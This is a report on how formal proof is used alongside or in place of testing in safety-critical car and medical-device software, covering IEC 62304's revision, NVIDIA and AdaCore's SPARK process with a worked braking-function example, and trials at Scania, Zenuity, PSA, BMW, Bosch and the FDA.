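The standards committee has been trying for years to replace the first edition of IEC 62304. European standards bodies dropped their project for a 2021 draft, according to iTeh Standards' *Health software*. ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, a project record from Serbia's standards institute, shows that a new working draft was approved in April 2025 to become a committee draft, scheduled for May 29, 2026. Johner (2026) reported in *IEC 62304 2nd Edition* that the revision was still under way on July 8.

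IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the proposed edition would cover all health software and replace the three classes with two levels. Level I would essentially replace Class A, and Level II would cover the present Classes B and C. If the committee applied the Class C design requirements to all of Level II, makers of Class B software would have to write a detailed design for every unit. They would then be closer to having contracts to prove, although a design in ordinary English is still far from a contract. If the committee chose the lighter Class B requirements instead, the standard would no longer require these designs for the most dangerous software, and its makers would have less to base contracts on.

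The second edition of IEC 62304 seems unlikely to include a ranked table of methods. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, which summarises a talk by a contributor to the draft, says the revision is meant to preserve the stability that manufacturers rely on. Regulators typically take two to three years after publication to adopt a new edition, according to MedDeviceGuide, an industry blog.

### The state of the art in European law

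The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software in accordance with the "state of the art", taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. It doesn't mention formal methods or define "state of the art". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, bases its definition of the term on established findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note in the standard, the term means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technology.

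Under that definition, the regulation does not require proof as long as most manufacturers rely on testing and review. A notified body can question weak evidence, but it would struggle to argue that every maker of Class C software must use a technique that few of them use.

The requirement could still become stricter without any change to the law. If several makers of insulin pumps began to prove their dosing code correct and notified bodies came to regard this as good practice, other manufacturers would have to explain why their tests were enough. This pressure could spread proof through an industry, but some companies would have to adopt it first for other reasons. Manufacturers also cannot assume that following IEC 62304 will always be enough. Johner reports growing doubts about whether the first edition still reflects the state of the art, though because of its age rather than its lack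 of advice on proof.

### Freedom to use proof, and credit for it

Manufacturers have good reason to believe they may use proof. IEC 62304 does not require testing of individual units, and the FDA repeatedly allows alternative approaches. Arcaini and colleagues present a whole development process based on formal models as compliant with both IEC 62304 and the FDA's 2002 principles. Engineers start with an abstract model, add detail in steps, check the model's properties and use it to generate tests for the code. However, the researchers judged compliance themselves, and their process still includes testing, so it does not show whether a regulator would accept a proof instead of a test.

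Neither the standard nor the guidance on premarket submissions guarantees that the FDA would accept proof in place of unit tests. Other companies can't treat the feedback on one company's Pre-Submission as a general rule. A cautious manufacturer would produce the unit test reports as well, since a delay in bringing a device to market could easily cost more than the tests. The lack of a rule is therefore little obstacle to a company that wants to use abstract interpretation or model checking to find more faults, but it matters much more to one that can afford proof only by dropping tests.

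The standards give car engineers slightly more support for using formal verification. They can show an assessor that ISO 26262 recommends it, although less strongly than several kinds of test. IEC 62304 does not put proof at a disadvantage to testing at unit level. But the FDA asks for unit test reports for high-risk devices sold in the United States, which has much the same effect as the higher rating for tests in ISO 26262, and the manufacturer has no recommendation of proof to cite in reply.

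## How proof replaces unit tests in NVIDIA's published process

ISO 26262 leaves each company to make its own case that a proof can replace a test. NVIDIA and AdaCore made the most detailed public case in a development process they published in 2025. The process covers software units up to ASIL D, and its central rule is that engineers do not test a requirement once a tool has proved that the code meets it.

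*AdaCore and NVIDIA Bring Ada, SPARK Languages to Autonomous Vehicle Development* (Cox, 2025) reported that the two companies would release the process for free. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars*, anyone may customise it. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes it as a starting point for companies to adapt into their own process. A company decides unit by unit whether to follow it, and in *Process*, NVIDIA expects it to suit only some of the software. Within a unit, engineers can prove some requirements and check the rest by inspection and testing.

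### Writing requirements as contracts

Suppose a function in an ASIL D braking unit limits the brake pressure that another part of the software requests. The pressure must never exceed 180 bar and may rise by at most 20 bar per control cycle.

Before writing any code for the function, engineers record its requirements in the file that declares it. Under NVIDIA's *Unit Requirements in ADS Files*, they express as many as they can as SPARK contracts and write the others as comments. For this function, the result might be:

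```ada
function Limit (Request, Previous : Natural) return Natural
with
  Pre  => Previous <= 180,
  Post => Limit'Result <= 180
          and Limit'Result <= Previous + 20
          and Limit'Result <= Request
          and (Limit'Result = 180
               or Limit'Result = Previous + 20
               or Limit'Result = Request);
-- When called, Limit shall return within 1 ms.
```

`Natural` here means a whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647, and `Limit'Result` is the value the function returns. The first three conditions after `Post` set upper limits on the result. A function that always returned zero would satisfy all three, so the last condition requires the result to equal one of the limits. Together, the four conditions require the result to be the smallest of the three limits.

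The time limit is a comment because SPARK contracts describe values and the flow of data, not running time. NVIDIA gives the example of a procedure that must finish within 10 ms. At ASIL C and D, engineers must write these informal requirements in a semi-formal notation such as EARS, a set of sentence patterns like "When [event], the [system] shall [response]". If only part of a requirement fits in a contract, they must split it into two requirements, one written as a contract and the other as a comment. They also explain each contract in English, give each requirement an identifier and link it to the higher-level requirement behind it. The example above omits these details.

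Before the code exists, the compiler and the prover can check that the contracts fit the declarations, but most contracts remain unproved until the code is written. A colleague who did not write the requirements then checks that they are complete, necessary and consistent with the system specification. No tool can replace this review, because if an engineer typed 1,800 instead of 180 in both the contract and the code, the proof would succeed, and so would any unit tests based on the same mistaken requirement.

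### Proving the code

A programmer might first write the body of the function like this:

```ada
if Request > Previous + 20 then
   return Previous + 20;
else
   return Natural'Min (Request, 180);
end if;
```

`Natural'Min` returns the smaller of two numbers. If the previous pressure is 50 bar and the request is 100 bar, the function returns 70 bar. If they are 170 and 185, it returns 180. Both results are correct, and the two tests execute every statement and exercise the only decision both ways. Because that decision has a single condition, they also achieve full MC/DC, the strictest coverage that ISO 26262 recommends. But if the previous pressure is 170 bar and the request is 250 bar, the function wrongly returns 190 bar.

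GNATprove, the tool that proves SPARK code, would find this fault when it tried to prove a condition arising from the first branch:

> For all *Request* ≥ 0 and all *Previous* from 0 to 180: if *Request* > *Previous* + 20, then *Previous* + 20 ≤ 180.

The condition fails when the previous pressure is above 160 bar and the request is high enough. GNATprove reports such failures in a short message, often with a counterexample. In IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), a program replaces one character in a five-character string. GNATprove proves that a call for position 2 is safe, but for position 10 it reports "precondition might fail" and adds "e.g. when N = 10".

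The programmer can repair the braking function by applying all three limits at once:

```ada
return Natural'Min (Request, Natural'Min (Previous + 20, 180));
```

GNATprove then has to establish four things:

- *Previous* + 20 does not overflow. The precondition keeps the sum at or below 200.
- The result does not exceed 180, *Previous* + 20 or *Request*.
- The result equals one of those three values.
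- Every SPARK caller passes a previous pressure of at most 180.

The last of these is easy to prove if the caller passes zero on the first cycle and the previous cycle's result on each later one, because the function's postcondition keeps that result within the limit.

In NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*, developers prove functions one by one as they write them, starting with the simplest. When GNATprove cannot finish a proof, they can allow it more steps, add intermediate assertions, simplify the code or change the contract. Changing the contract needs care, because the faulty version of the braking function would pass if the programmer tightened the precondition to *Previous* ≤ 160. GNATprove would then report a problem in the caller, which can't guarantee that limit, but only if the caller is also in SPARK. NVIDIA allows a tighter precondition only where developers still expect every caller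 to satisfy it.

If nothing else works, developers can tell GNATprove to assume a condition or can suppress a message, with a written reason. They may do so only if the tool has found no counterexample that proves the code wrong. They can also exclude a function from proof. Its contracts then go back to being requirements that people inspect and test.

When the unit is complete, developers delete all intermediate results and run GNATprove again. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* treats any error, warning or unproved check as a failure. Other tools check the coding rules and stack memory use. The static analyser CodePeer looks for likely errors, but developers ignore its messages about proved code.

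Reviewers check what the tools can't. They examine each assumption, each suppressed message and all code outside the proof, and they read the implementation to see whether it meets the informal requirements and whether they can understand it. They record their answers in NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists*, and the unit fails if any answer is not an unequivocal "yes". NVIDIA wants assessors to use the same checklists, arguing that those written without proof in mind are likely to emphasize the wrong areas.

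NVIDIA's *Unit Design* also suggests a way for a sceptical reviewer to check the method. The reviewer puts a fault into the code, for example by restoring the faulty version of the braking function, and confirms that the proof fails. The check requires no brake hardware. It shows that the tool catches that fault, but not that it would catch every fault.

### The tests that remain

A contract counts as formally verified only if GNATprove analyses all the code in the unit that must satisfy it. NVIDIA then requires no tests of that contract, whether derived from the requirement, boundary values or the interface, because it holds that the proof gives enough confidence. For the braking function, nobody has to write tests for 179, 180 and 181 bar. AdaCore's *Gold Level*, part of its SPARK documentation, also describes proof as a way to "reduce or completely eliminate unit testing".

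The time limit still needs tests. NVIDIA asks for test cases that cover the requirement's boundary values and equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the software should handle the same way. A tester could make three calls on the product's processor, one where the request decides the result (previous pressure 90, request 100), one where the permitted rise does (50 and 250) and one where the ceiling does (170 and 250). The test passes if each call returns within 1 ms, though a call could still take longer under conditions nobody tried.

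Engineers then run the unit tests a second time with the contracts compiled into the program as checks. If a value violates a contract or a written assumption, the program raises an exception and the test fails. These checks help mainly where proved and unproved Ada code meet. Contracts are also useful in code that nobody intends to prove, because testers don't have to write the checks by hand.

A unit needs no unit tests if all its requirements are formal, GNATprove proves them all, and the unit uses no generic code (templates that other code fills in with specific types). The company can then cite the published process in place of a test specification. The unit still has to go through integration testing with the rest of the software.

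### Coverage and the adjusted ASIL

Dropping tests creates a problem with structural coverage. Three timing tests would execute the single statement in the repaired braking function, but a larger unit might have hundreds of branches that so few tests would miss. NVIDIA deals with this partly by letting engineers accept a coverage gap in a fully proved subprogram (Ada's term for a function or procedure), meaning one where all the applicable requirements and design constraints are formal and GNATprove has analysed the code.

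The braking function does not qualify, because its time limit is informal. It would qualify if the engineers instead set a time limit for the whole control cycle and attached it to the procedure that calls the function. The amount of testing a company has to do can therefore depend on where it places its informal requirements.

The process can also reduce the coverage target for the unit as a whole. NVIDIA's *Terminology* calls a unit "clean" if it contains no assumptions, suppressed messages or unproved code that a reviewer would have to examine. A clean unit's "cleanliness-adjusted ASIL" is the highest ASIL among its informal safety requirements, or QM if it has none. Other units keep their original ASIL. The table applies this to the ASIL D braking unit, assuming the time limit is its only informal requirement.

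| Braking unit | Adjusted ASIL | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, time limit rated ASIL D | D | Statements and MC/DC |
| Clean, time limit rated ASIL B | B | Statements and decisions |
| Clean, no informal safety requirement | QM | None |
| One unproved assumption anywhere in the unit | D | Statements and MC/DC |

The second row is realistic. NVIDIA limits availability requirements, which demand that software keep working, to ASIL B, because meeting them at ASIL C or D would require expensive recovery from any corruption. Safety software typically uses redundancy to limit how much code has these higher-rated requirements. The requirement to send a pressure command on time might be rated ASIL B if an independent monitor would notice a delay and bring in a backup.

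The last row is a strong reason for engineers to keep code that is hard to prove separate from the rest. Software that reads hardware usually needs an assumption, because GNATprove can prove little about values that change outside the program. If the braking function shared a unit with the code that reads the pressure sensor, one assumption about the sensor would restore the full coverage target for both. NVIDIA suggests putting hardware access in separate units.

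NVIDIA defends the lower target by arguing that ISO 26262 recommends the coverage measures but does not strictly require them, and that GNATprove covers 100% of the formal requirements. Its second argument concerns units that share memory, which companies normally develop to the same ASIL because a fault in one could overwrite another's data, call its functions unexpectedly, or hang and delay it. NVIDIA argues that GNATprove, together with stack analysis and a separate safety analysis, controls these risks well enough when the unit is clean.

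But coverage also helps engineers find code that does something nobody asked for, and a proof that the code meets its requirements does not automatically rule out extra behaviour. NVIDIA addresses this with a rule that a SPARK procedure must declare every global variable it reads or writes, and GNATprove enforces the declaration. NVIDIA's method for excluding unintended functions draws on *Testing or Formal Verification*, a paper about aviation software listed in its *Bibliography*.

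This answer is convincing for the braking function, which changes no global variables and whose contract specifies the exact result. It is weaker for a procedure that updates a lot of data under a contract that restricts only part of it. GNATprove would confirm which variables the procedure changes, but the unrestricted ones could take any value of their type. NVIDIA tells engineers to write contracts that fully cover changes to data, and reviewers judge whether they have.

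If gaps remain in the test coverage of unproved code, engineers first look for a requirement or part of the design that they tested too little. They are not allowed to write a test merely to reach an unexecuted line. They can also remove unintended code, or describe the design in more detail and test that. They may explain why a gap is harmless only at an adjusted ASIL of C or below. At D, they have to use fault injection if proof and ordinary tests leave a gap. The final report on the unit contains the exact commands and tool outputs, the test results and the completed checklists, and states whether verification passed or failed.

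### What the proof depends on

GNATprove's results are sound only under certain conditions. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* lists 34 of them and, for nearly every one, names the development step meant to ensure it holds. Some of these conditions would matter to any car maker.

GNATprove doesn't warn that a program might run out of memory, so engineers analyse the stack separately. If a subprogram needs more than five times the median stack space, engineers must name it in the design and state an upper limit. GNATprove must also use the same processor settings as the compiler, or it could miss an overflow that occurs only on the product's processor, as in the averaging function.

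A proof about floating-point code is valid only if the compiler and hardware follow the IEEE 754 arithmetic standard. NVIDIA avoids this dependency with a coding rule that forbids floating point. A company can make an exception and have reviewers examine it, but the unit is then no longer clean and loses its lower coverage target. The rule doesn't affect the braking function, which uses whole numbers of bar for pressure, but it could seriously restrict a company that has designed its control algorithms in floating point.

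Fourteen of the 34 assumptions concern programs that are only partly in SPARK. If a C program called the braking function with a previous pressure close to the type's maximum, the addition would overflow. GNATprove could not have warned of this, because it does not analyse C. The contracts would not catch it at run time either, because NVIDIA removes them from the production build. NVIDIA also lets developers switch off Ada's built-in overflow checks in proved code, on the grounds that the proof makes them unnecessary. Someone therefore has to verify the C caller by other means.

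The list of assumptions matches the May 2024 documentation for SPARK 24.1, but the bibliography cites the manuals for version 25.1. A company that adopts the process would have to check the list against the documentation for the version it uses.

### Ada only

The process applies only to units written entirely in Ada. A company can use these units alongside existing C or C++ units in the same application.

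NVIDIA also leaves out software architecture, concurrency, safety analysis and the porting of existing C or C++ code. The first three are normal parts of car software development, and a company would already have some way of handling them, though perhaps not one that satisfies GNATprove's assumptions. Porting is a bigger omission, because a supplier with years of tested C code would have to choose what to rewrite, train its engineers in a new language and repeat verification work it has already paid for. The process would help such a supplier mainly with new units.

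### TÜV SÜD's review and NVIDIA's products

The assessor TÜV SÜD reviewed the first version of the process, which is better evidence than a tool vendor's assurance that its product suits the standard. However, NVIDIA states that the document does not guarantee TÜV SÜD's "acceptance or endorsement", and that the original contributors may not systematically review later changes. A company that drops its unit tests in reliance on this process would still have to persuade its own assessor.

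NVIDIA also writes that the document is not meant to represent its current internal process, so the rule against testing proved requirements doesn't show that NVIDIA skipped those tests for software it has shipped.

Most of the public information about that software comes from AdaCore, which sells the tools. According to an AdaCore case study, NVIDIA's interest began with security. Its software security team asked, "What if we just stopped using C?", a proposition Daniel Rohrer called "fairly heretical". *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, 2020), a talk by an AdaCore employee, dates NVIDIA's investigation of SPARK for its most sensitive firmware to 2018. *ADACORE, NVIDIA Accelerate ISO 26262 Compliance by Securing Critical Firmware* (Embedded Computing Design, 2019) reported that by February 2019 the two companies were rewriting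 selected safety-critical firmware for driver assistance and automated driving from C into Ada and SPARK.

AdaCore's *NVIDIA Using RecordFlux and SPARK to Implement SPDM for Secure Computing* describes a library that lets a device prove its identity and security properties to other equipment. The library implements part of an industry protocol, and AdaCore says its integration is still to come. It is a good candidate for proof because it handles complex messages that an attacker might have manipulated, but it is very different from a braking function.

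AdaCore's *High Assurance Software Solutions for the Automotive Industry* says that Ada and SPARK are used in "some of the most critical components" of NVIDIA's DRIVE software. Elektor Magazine's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* uses almost the same words. The phrase doesn't specify how many components this covers, or how much of their code is in SPARK rather than ordinary Ada. It also doesn't distinguish a proof that rules out run-time errors from a proof that a component meets its requirements.

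NVIDIA's own statements are more general. NVIDIA's *Maximum Security Vision* confirms that the company is bringing both languages into its platform and says proof can find faults earlier and reduce waste. When it announced a safety inspection lab, NVIDIA wrote that version 6.0 of DriveOS, its operating system for cars, would conform to ASIL D "upon certification release". AdaCore adds that certification required a development process that uses formal methods.

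Together, these accounts make it very likely that NVIDIA uses SPARK in software for cars and has proved at least some of that software free of run-time errors, which is the first degree of adoption. They don't show that NVIDIA has reached the third degree, which requires an assessor to accept a proof in place of unit tests on a particular product. An ASIL D certificate for DriveOS wouldn't show this either, because NVIDIA could have obtained it by supplying both the proofs and the tests.

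## Trials and production use at car and truck makers

NVIDIA's process suits new code in Ada, but most vehicle software is in C, which engineers write by hand or generate from graphical models. Several car and truck makers have tried to verify such code. They proved some useful properties and found faults that tests had missed, but none of the trials led an assessor to accept a proof in place of a test.

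### Six case studies at Scania

Scania, a Swedish maker of heavy trucks and buses, has published both its successes and its failures with formal verification. In *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (2018), Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues described six case studies that the company had run over eight years. They concluded that they had "so far failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale".

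Three of the studies used deductive verification on modules written in C. The others compared two model checkers on a fuel gauge, tried automatically generated tests, and checked whether the detailed requirements for the steering software were enough to guarantee its safety goal. The people who did the work, many of them master's students, had some experience with formal methods but were not experts. Researchers helped them, and a study typically took several months.

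The most successful study, which Gurov, Lidström and colleagues, in *Deductive Functional Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded C-Code*, had reported earlier, concerned a module that controls a truck's two steering circuits. If the primary circuit stops providing power steering while the truck is moving, the secondary circuit must take over. According to Lidström, in *Deductive verification of industrial automotive C code*, a set of slides from 2019, the requirements define "moving" as faster than 2 km/h and "stationary" as slower than 1 km/h. The code need not contain a variable for this, so the team added one to the specification and wrote two postconditions:

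> If the speed was above 2 km/h when the function was called, *moving* is true when it returns.
>
> If the speed was below 1 km/h when the function was called, *moving* is false when it returns.

On their own, these conditions allow any answer between 1 and 2 km/h, so a program could satisfy both and still switch back and forth at a steady 1.5 km/h. Engineers often discover such gaps only when they have to write a requirement as a formula.

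The module had 27 requirements. The team judged 14 of them suitable because they defined outputs in terms of inputs and concerned only this module. It proved 10 and ran out of time for the other four. A company hoping to replace its tests would care more about the 17 unproved requirements than about the success rate among the suitable ones.

VCC, a prover for C code, took 165 seconds to check the whole module, but the manual work took far longer. Lidström counts about 700 lines of annotations for about 1,400 lines of code, because each of the ten functions needed its own contract. The team tried to avoid some of this work by inlining, which means copying a function's body into the code that calls it, but the proof time then rose so steeply that some runs had not finished after hours.

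The second module calculates how much torque a truck loses in its driveline. The team wanted to prove that the sum of several losses always stays within a given interval, but never managed it. The module uses floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation, and VCC could not handle them. A better prover would have solved that problem, but the specification was also inadequate. It consisted of a flow chart and a more detailed state diagram for one small part, and it did not describe the module's interface precisely.

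The third module monitors another module's output to prevent a clutch in the gearbox from engaging unintentionally. Nyberg and colleagues give no proof result for it, but they recommend the design. If a small monitor checks every safety-critical output of a large module, engineers can prove the monitor correct and only test the large module.

### Why Scania did not go further

Poor requirements caused trouble in every study. When requirements were ambiguous or contradictory, the team read the code to find out what the software was supposed to do. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have proved only that the code does what it does. Such a proof can still rule out an overflow, or show later that a change has altered the behaviour, but it cannot reveal that the original programmer misunderstood what the truck needed.

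Scania's way of working contributed to the problem, because a prover can't use knowledge that engineers haven't written down. The same engineer may gather the requirements, design the software, write it and test it, and the company relies more on its engineers' knowledge than on documents.

Old code was another obstacle. Scania has a single product line and changes some of its software every week, but little of each update is entirely new. Provers work best on code with a simple structure and a restricted set of language features, so the company would have had to rewrite much of its existing code.

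The tools also required more expertise than they first appeared to. Engineers found it easy to state requirements in Simulink, the graphical modelling tool they used every day, but only a specialist could predict which models its prover would handle. With VCC, someone who misunderstood the theory could write an annotation that described a bug as correct behaviour, and the proof would succeed. Scania would have had to recruit specialists, but its managers wanted evidence that the methods worked before spending the money, and the company could hardly produce that evidence without specialists.

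ISO 26262 did not break this deadlock. Nyberg and colleagues write that the standard recommends formal verification but does not require it, so a company needs another reason to use it, such as lower cost. They thought automated driving might eventually provide one by creating more highly critical software than companies could test. They also hoped that successful pilot projects would persuade the standard's writers to recommend proof more strongly or even require it, in which case stricter rules would follow industry adoption rather than cause it.

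### Scania's later work with KTH

Scania and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have continued the research. In 2019 Lidström argued that deductive verification needed almost complete automation, and the group has since built tools that work out contracts for helper functions. The group also reported, in the *Industrial Innovation Papers* of Requirements Engineering 2024, on verifying automotive software after it had been written, starting from informal requirements. The researchers later reused some contracts from that work.

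*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses a gap in ordinary contracts. A module might calculate a warning correctly but also call a function in another module that it should not call. If the contract describes only the warning, the proof still succeeds. The researchers therefore wrote 17 rules for how modules may interact, and a short contract for each module that lists the outside functions it may call and the order in which it must call them. Their tool checks most of the rules but not yet the order of the calls, so it could miss a module that writes a signal before initialising it.

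The researchers applied the method to two safety-critical modules that Scania's engineers had written by hand for its trucks:

- The first warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. To prevent a flickering warning light, it counts up while the sensor reports a low level and down otherwise, and switches the warning on only at an upper limit and off only at zero.
- The second blocks two gearbox valves in an electric vehicle when shifting could make the motor run too fast.

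The prover verified all 80 conditions for the first module and all 86 for the second, including freedom from run-time errors, in less than 15 seconds per module. A separate tool reported breaches of a common set of C coding rules in both modules, some of them only in shared header files. The researchers attribute the breaches to Scania's own version of the rules rather than to unsafe behaviour.

Each module took a verification engineer about two weeks, mostly on the functional contracts. The fluid module has 88 lines of C and 271 lines of contracts, though 109 of those describe outside functions that other modules may also use. At two weeks each, 500 modules of this size would take about 20 engineer-years. A large truck maker could afford that for its most critical software, but would find it hard to justify for all its software. Rechecking a module is much faster, taking less than a minute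 and a half for all the tools together.

The requirements had not improved much. Amilon and colleagues struggled to write contracts for the fluid module because its requirements were poor, and they again consulted the existing code to settle ambiguities. They call functional specification and verification a bottleneck. The technical result is much stronger than in 2018, because they proved every condition they generated for both modules. But researchers did the proofs on finished code, and the paper doesn't report that Scania dropped any tests.

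### Zenuity, Zenseact and the wrong lane

Zenuity, a Swedish developer of automated-driving software, compared three methods of checking whether a car always moves to the side it has indicated. *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) describes the comparison, which used a module of Zenuity's own code. The module, which was still in development, managed a lane change from the first request to completion.

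Earlier work at the company had shown that in some circumstances the car could indicate right, check the traffic on the right and then move left. The comparison therefore tested whether each method would expose a known fault.

Two of the methods explored the states of a hand-built model of the code. Supremica, a tool from control theory, searched about 1.5 million states in less than a second and produced a sequence of 43 events that led to the fault. The checker for TLA+, a language for describing systems mathematically, found a five-step sequence. Engineers could follow either sequence to find the cause, provided the model matched the code.

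For the third method, the researchers rewrote the module in SPARK. The prover verified most of the contracts but correctly failed to verify the one about the lane change, since that requirement was false. Its messages did not make clear whether the code was wrong or the contracts were too weak, and the researchers would have needed more manual analysis to decide. They blamed this on adding the contracts after writing the code, and recommended writing the contracts first. They also found SPARK better suited than the other two methods to ruling out run-time errors.

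Even so, Zenseact, which grew out of Zenuity, chose SPARK. Just Auto reports that the company had looked at four methods in 2018 and judged SPARK the best fit for certification. Tamatea McGlinn, who describes the decision, says the company needed a way of working that satisfied ISO 26262's recommendations for ASIL C and D, and that C++ was too complex for this to be practical. The choice makes sense despite the earlier result because SPARK analyses the code itself rather than a model of it.

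Unlike at Scania, the standard's recommendations influenced Zenseact's choice even though they were not mandatory. But the article promotes SPARK and directs readers to its vendor, AdaCore. It doesn't specify what Zenseact has proved or whether any of the software is in cars on the road.

### Driver assistance and lighting at PSA

Groupe PSA, the French maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars that is now part of Stellantis, supported a doctoral project on methods that its ordinary engineers could use. Taha (2018), one of the supervisors, told a conference that no standard development process included formal methods yet, so each company had to create its own.

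*Automotive Embedded Software Design Using Formal Methods*, a thesis by Todorov (2020), describes several trials. In one, an engineer with brief training modelled a function that manages a car's level of automation. Attempts to prove that the function met its safety requirements revealed a design error and showed that some requirements left out the conditions under which they applied.

Another trial concerned the software that keeps a car's lights on unless the driver switches them off. After the model had passed all its tests, the designer tried to prove eleven properties drawn from the safety requirements and found two bugs. Stating the properties and analysing the results took only minutes. Todorov concedes that tests with full MC/DC coverage might have found the same bugs, but estimates that reaching that coverage can take weeks or months for some models. The team then ran Astrée, an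 abstract-interpretation tool, on the generated code and found two possible overflows that could have caused an endless loop. After the team fixed them, the tools proved that no run-time errors remained.

Cruise control was harder because one requirement involves a timer. The function must switch off if the car has been braking hard for two seconds while the brake-pedal sensor reports nothing. The prover worked by induction, assuming that the property had held for a number of steps and trying to show that it would hold at the next one. Each step represented 50 milliseconds, so two seconds took 40 steps and a two-minute version of the requirement took 2,400.

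The program and the property each had a counter for the elapsed time. The prover had no information relating the two, so it could not rule out impossible situations in which the property's counter had reached 2,400 and the program's was still near zero. Ruling these out required an extra fact, such as that the program's counter never falls behind the property's. Todorov modified an open-source prover to guess facts of this kind, a change that an engineer with a commercial tool could not have made. Comparing only like quantities, such as speeds with speeds, kept the number of guesses manageable. The modified prover proved each of two variants of the two-minute requirement in less than five seconds. Three existing tools had each failed to prove at least one of them within two hours.

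A square-root function was hard to verify even though it was only a few dozen lines long. It interpolated between values in a table. Frama-C, a set of tools for verifying C, proved a version with 8 table entries but initially failed on the real one, which had 41. The proof succeeded for a version in SPARK, and also for the C version once Frama-C's developers supplied a different connection to the underlying solvers. Yet the function accepted only 10,001 inputs in its normal range, so a tester could have tried them all.

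### Closer to production

BMW's published work comes from the design stage. In *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) checked the logic that decides which backup takes over when part of an automated-driving system fails. They modelled 42 kinds of failure, alone and in pairs, which gave 1,806 cases. Checking them all took about 30 hours on a 40-core computer.

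To make this feasible, the researchers had to limit each check to 70 steps of 10 milliseconds, which covered only the first 0.7 seconds of operation. They chose the limit because the system should start up, go through the failures and settle again within that time, but they did not prove that nothing could go wrong later. The model also simplified the timing of messages between control units. Fritzsch and colleagues conclude that formal verification can complement testing but cannot replace it.

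The supplier Bosch provides better evidence of full-scale use. Todorov cites a 2019 paper on Bosch's experience using Astrée to analyse complete vehicle software together with the operating system. Such an analysis can require more than 128 gigabytes of memory, but the results indicate that it works on large automotive systems. They do not show that Bosch analyses every release this way or resolves every alarm.

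A car maker could also buy software that someone else has formally verified. The best-known candidate is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). Todorov describes the proof of seL4 but doesn't connect it with any vehicle. A car that used seL4 would benefit from the proof, but using it would not mean that the car's maker had adopted formal verification in any of the four degrees. The proof also would not cover the braking or steering programs that ran on the kernel.

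The table sets out which degree of adoption each case comes closest to, and what is missing.

| Software | Who did the work | What they established | Nearest degree | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scania steering module | Scania staff and students, with KTH | 10 of 27 requirements hold in the code | 3 | Certification credit |
| Scania fluid and gearbox modules | KTH and Scania researchers | Functional contracts hold; no run-time errors | 3 | Certification credit |
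| Zenuity lane change | Zenuity and Chalmers University of Technology | A known fault appears in two models | 2 | Continued use |
| Zenseact's SPARK code | Zenseact engineers | Not public | 1 or 3 | Details of proofs and products |
| PSA lighting | PSA designer and doctoral researcher | Model meets safety properties; no run-time errors in the code | 1 and 2 | Routine use |
| BMW backup logic | University of Stuttgart and BMW | Model handles 1,806 failure cases for 70 steps | 2 | Continued use |
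| Bosch vehicle software | Bosch | Whole-system analysis for run-time errors is feasible | 1 | Evidence of routine use |

Bosch's work and NVIDIA's firmware written in SPARK are the strongest public signs that companies have used verifiers on software for cars on sale. Both point mainly to the first degree.

### What companies publish and what they keep to themselves

Published cases make proof look easier than it would be in an ordinary project. Todorov says that most publications on formal methods describe experiments by research departments rather than production use, and that this is largely true of Toyota's papers. A trial at Volvo Cars, reported in *Formal Verification of Charging Control Software Using Simulink Design Verifier* (Andersson, 2020), was a master's thesis project. Researchers can choose a module that suits their tool and stop when they have an interesting result, whereas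 a development team has to work on whatever module comes next and has less reason to write a paper if the attempt fails.

Software can also be called "verified" when the proofs cover very little of its behaviour. After proving the safety properties of the PSA cruise control, Todorov made small changes to the model, such as altering a constant or an operator, and ran the proofs again. The properties were true and useful, but they still held for 61% of the altered models, so the proofs would have missed most of these changes to the cruise control's behaviour.

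Companies have good reasons to keep real use confidential. Amilon and colleagues could not publish Scania's code, its full requirements or most of their own contracts. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019), the third in a series of papers on verifying Ford software, notes that the whole series used only features rated QM, not safety-critical ones. Whatever Ford's reasons, outsiders cannot learn from studies like these how a company verifies its brakes. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, tried Todorov's improved prover on production models that it could not share. It reported that the tool took seconds to prove properties that could not be proved before. This result is public only because Todorov mentioned it in the thesis.

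Routine use is especially easy to miss. A supplier that runs Astrée on every release has nothing new to present at a conference and may not want competitors to know its development methods. The first degree of adoption and model checking of designs could therefore both be much more common than the literature suggests.

The third degree would be harder to hide, because an assessor would know about it and so would the tool's vendor, which could use the case to win other customers. AdaCore already advertises its work with NVIDIA and Zenseact but doesn't name a car product for which an assessor accepted proofs in place of unit tests. Confidentiality agreements could explain the omission, but it is still some evidence that such cases are rare.

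## Formal methods in medical device studies

Manufacturers and universities did most of the published work on verifying vehicle software. In medical devices, the regulator also took part. From about 2006 to 2014, FDA researchers applied formal methods to infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into the body. They and their academic partners found faults in commercial pumps.

### The Generic Infusion Pump project

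The FDA and the University of Pennsylvania wanted to spare manufacturers most of the formal work. Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2007) described the plan in *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model*. Researchers would build a model of one type of pump, verify it and generate tests from it. The FDA could then run the same tests on every manufacturer's pump of that type without looking at the code.

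The team chose pumps that let patients control their own pain relief. Such a pump delivers a drug at a steady rate and gives an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button. The researchers listed hazards such as overdoses, blocked tubes and air bubbles, and wrote requirements to prevent them. For example, a bolus must not take the total above the maximum dose or follow the previous bolus too soon. If the sensor detects air, the pump must stop before the bubble can reach the patient:

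> stopping time < tubing volume ÷ (maximum pump speed × (1 + speed tolerance))

With 2 ml of tubing, a maximum speed of 1,000 ml an hour and a tolerance of 10%, the pump would have to stop within about 6.5 seconds.

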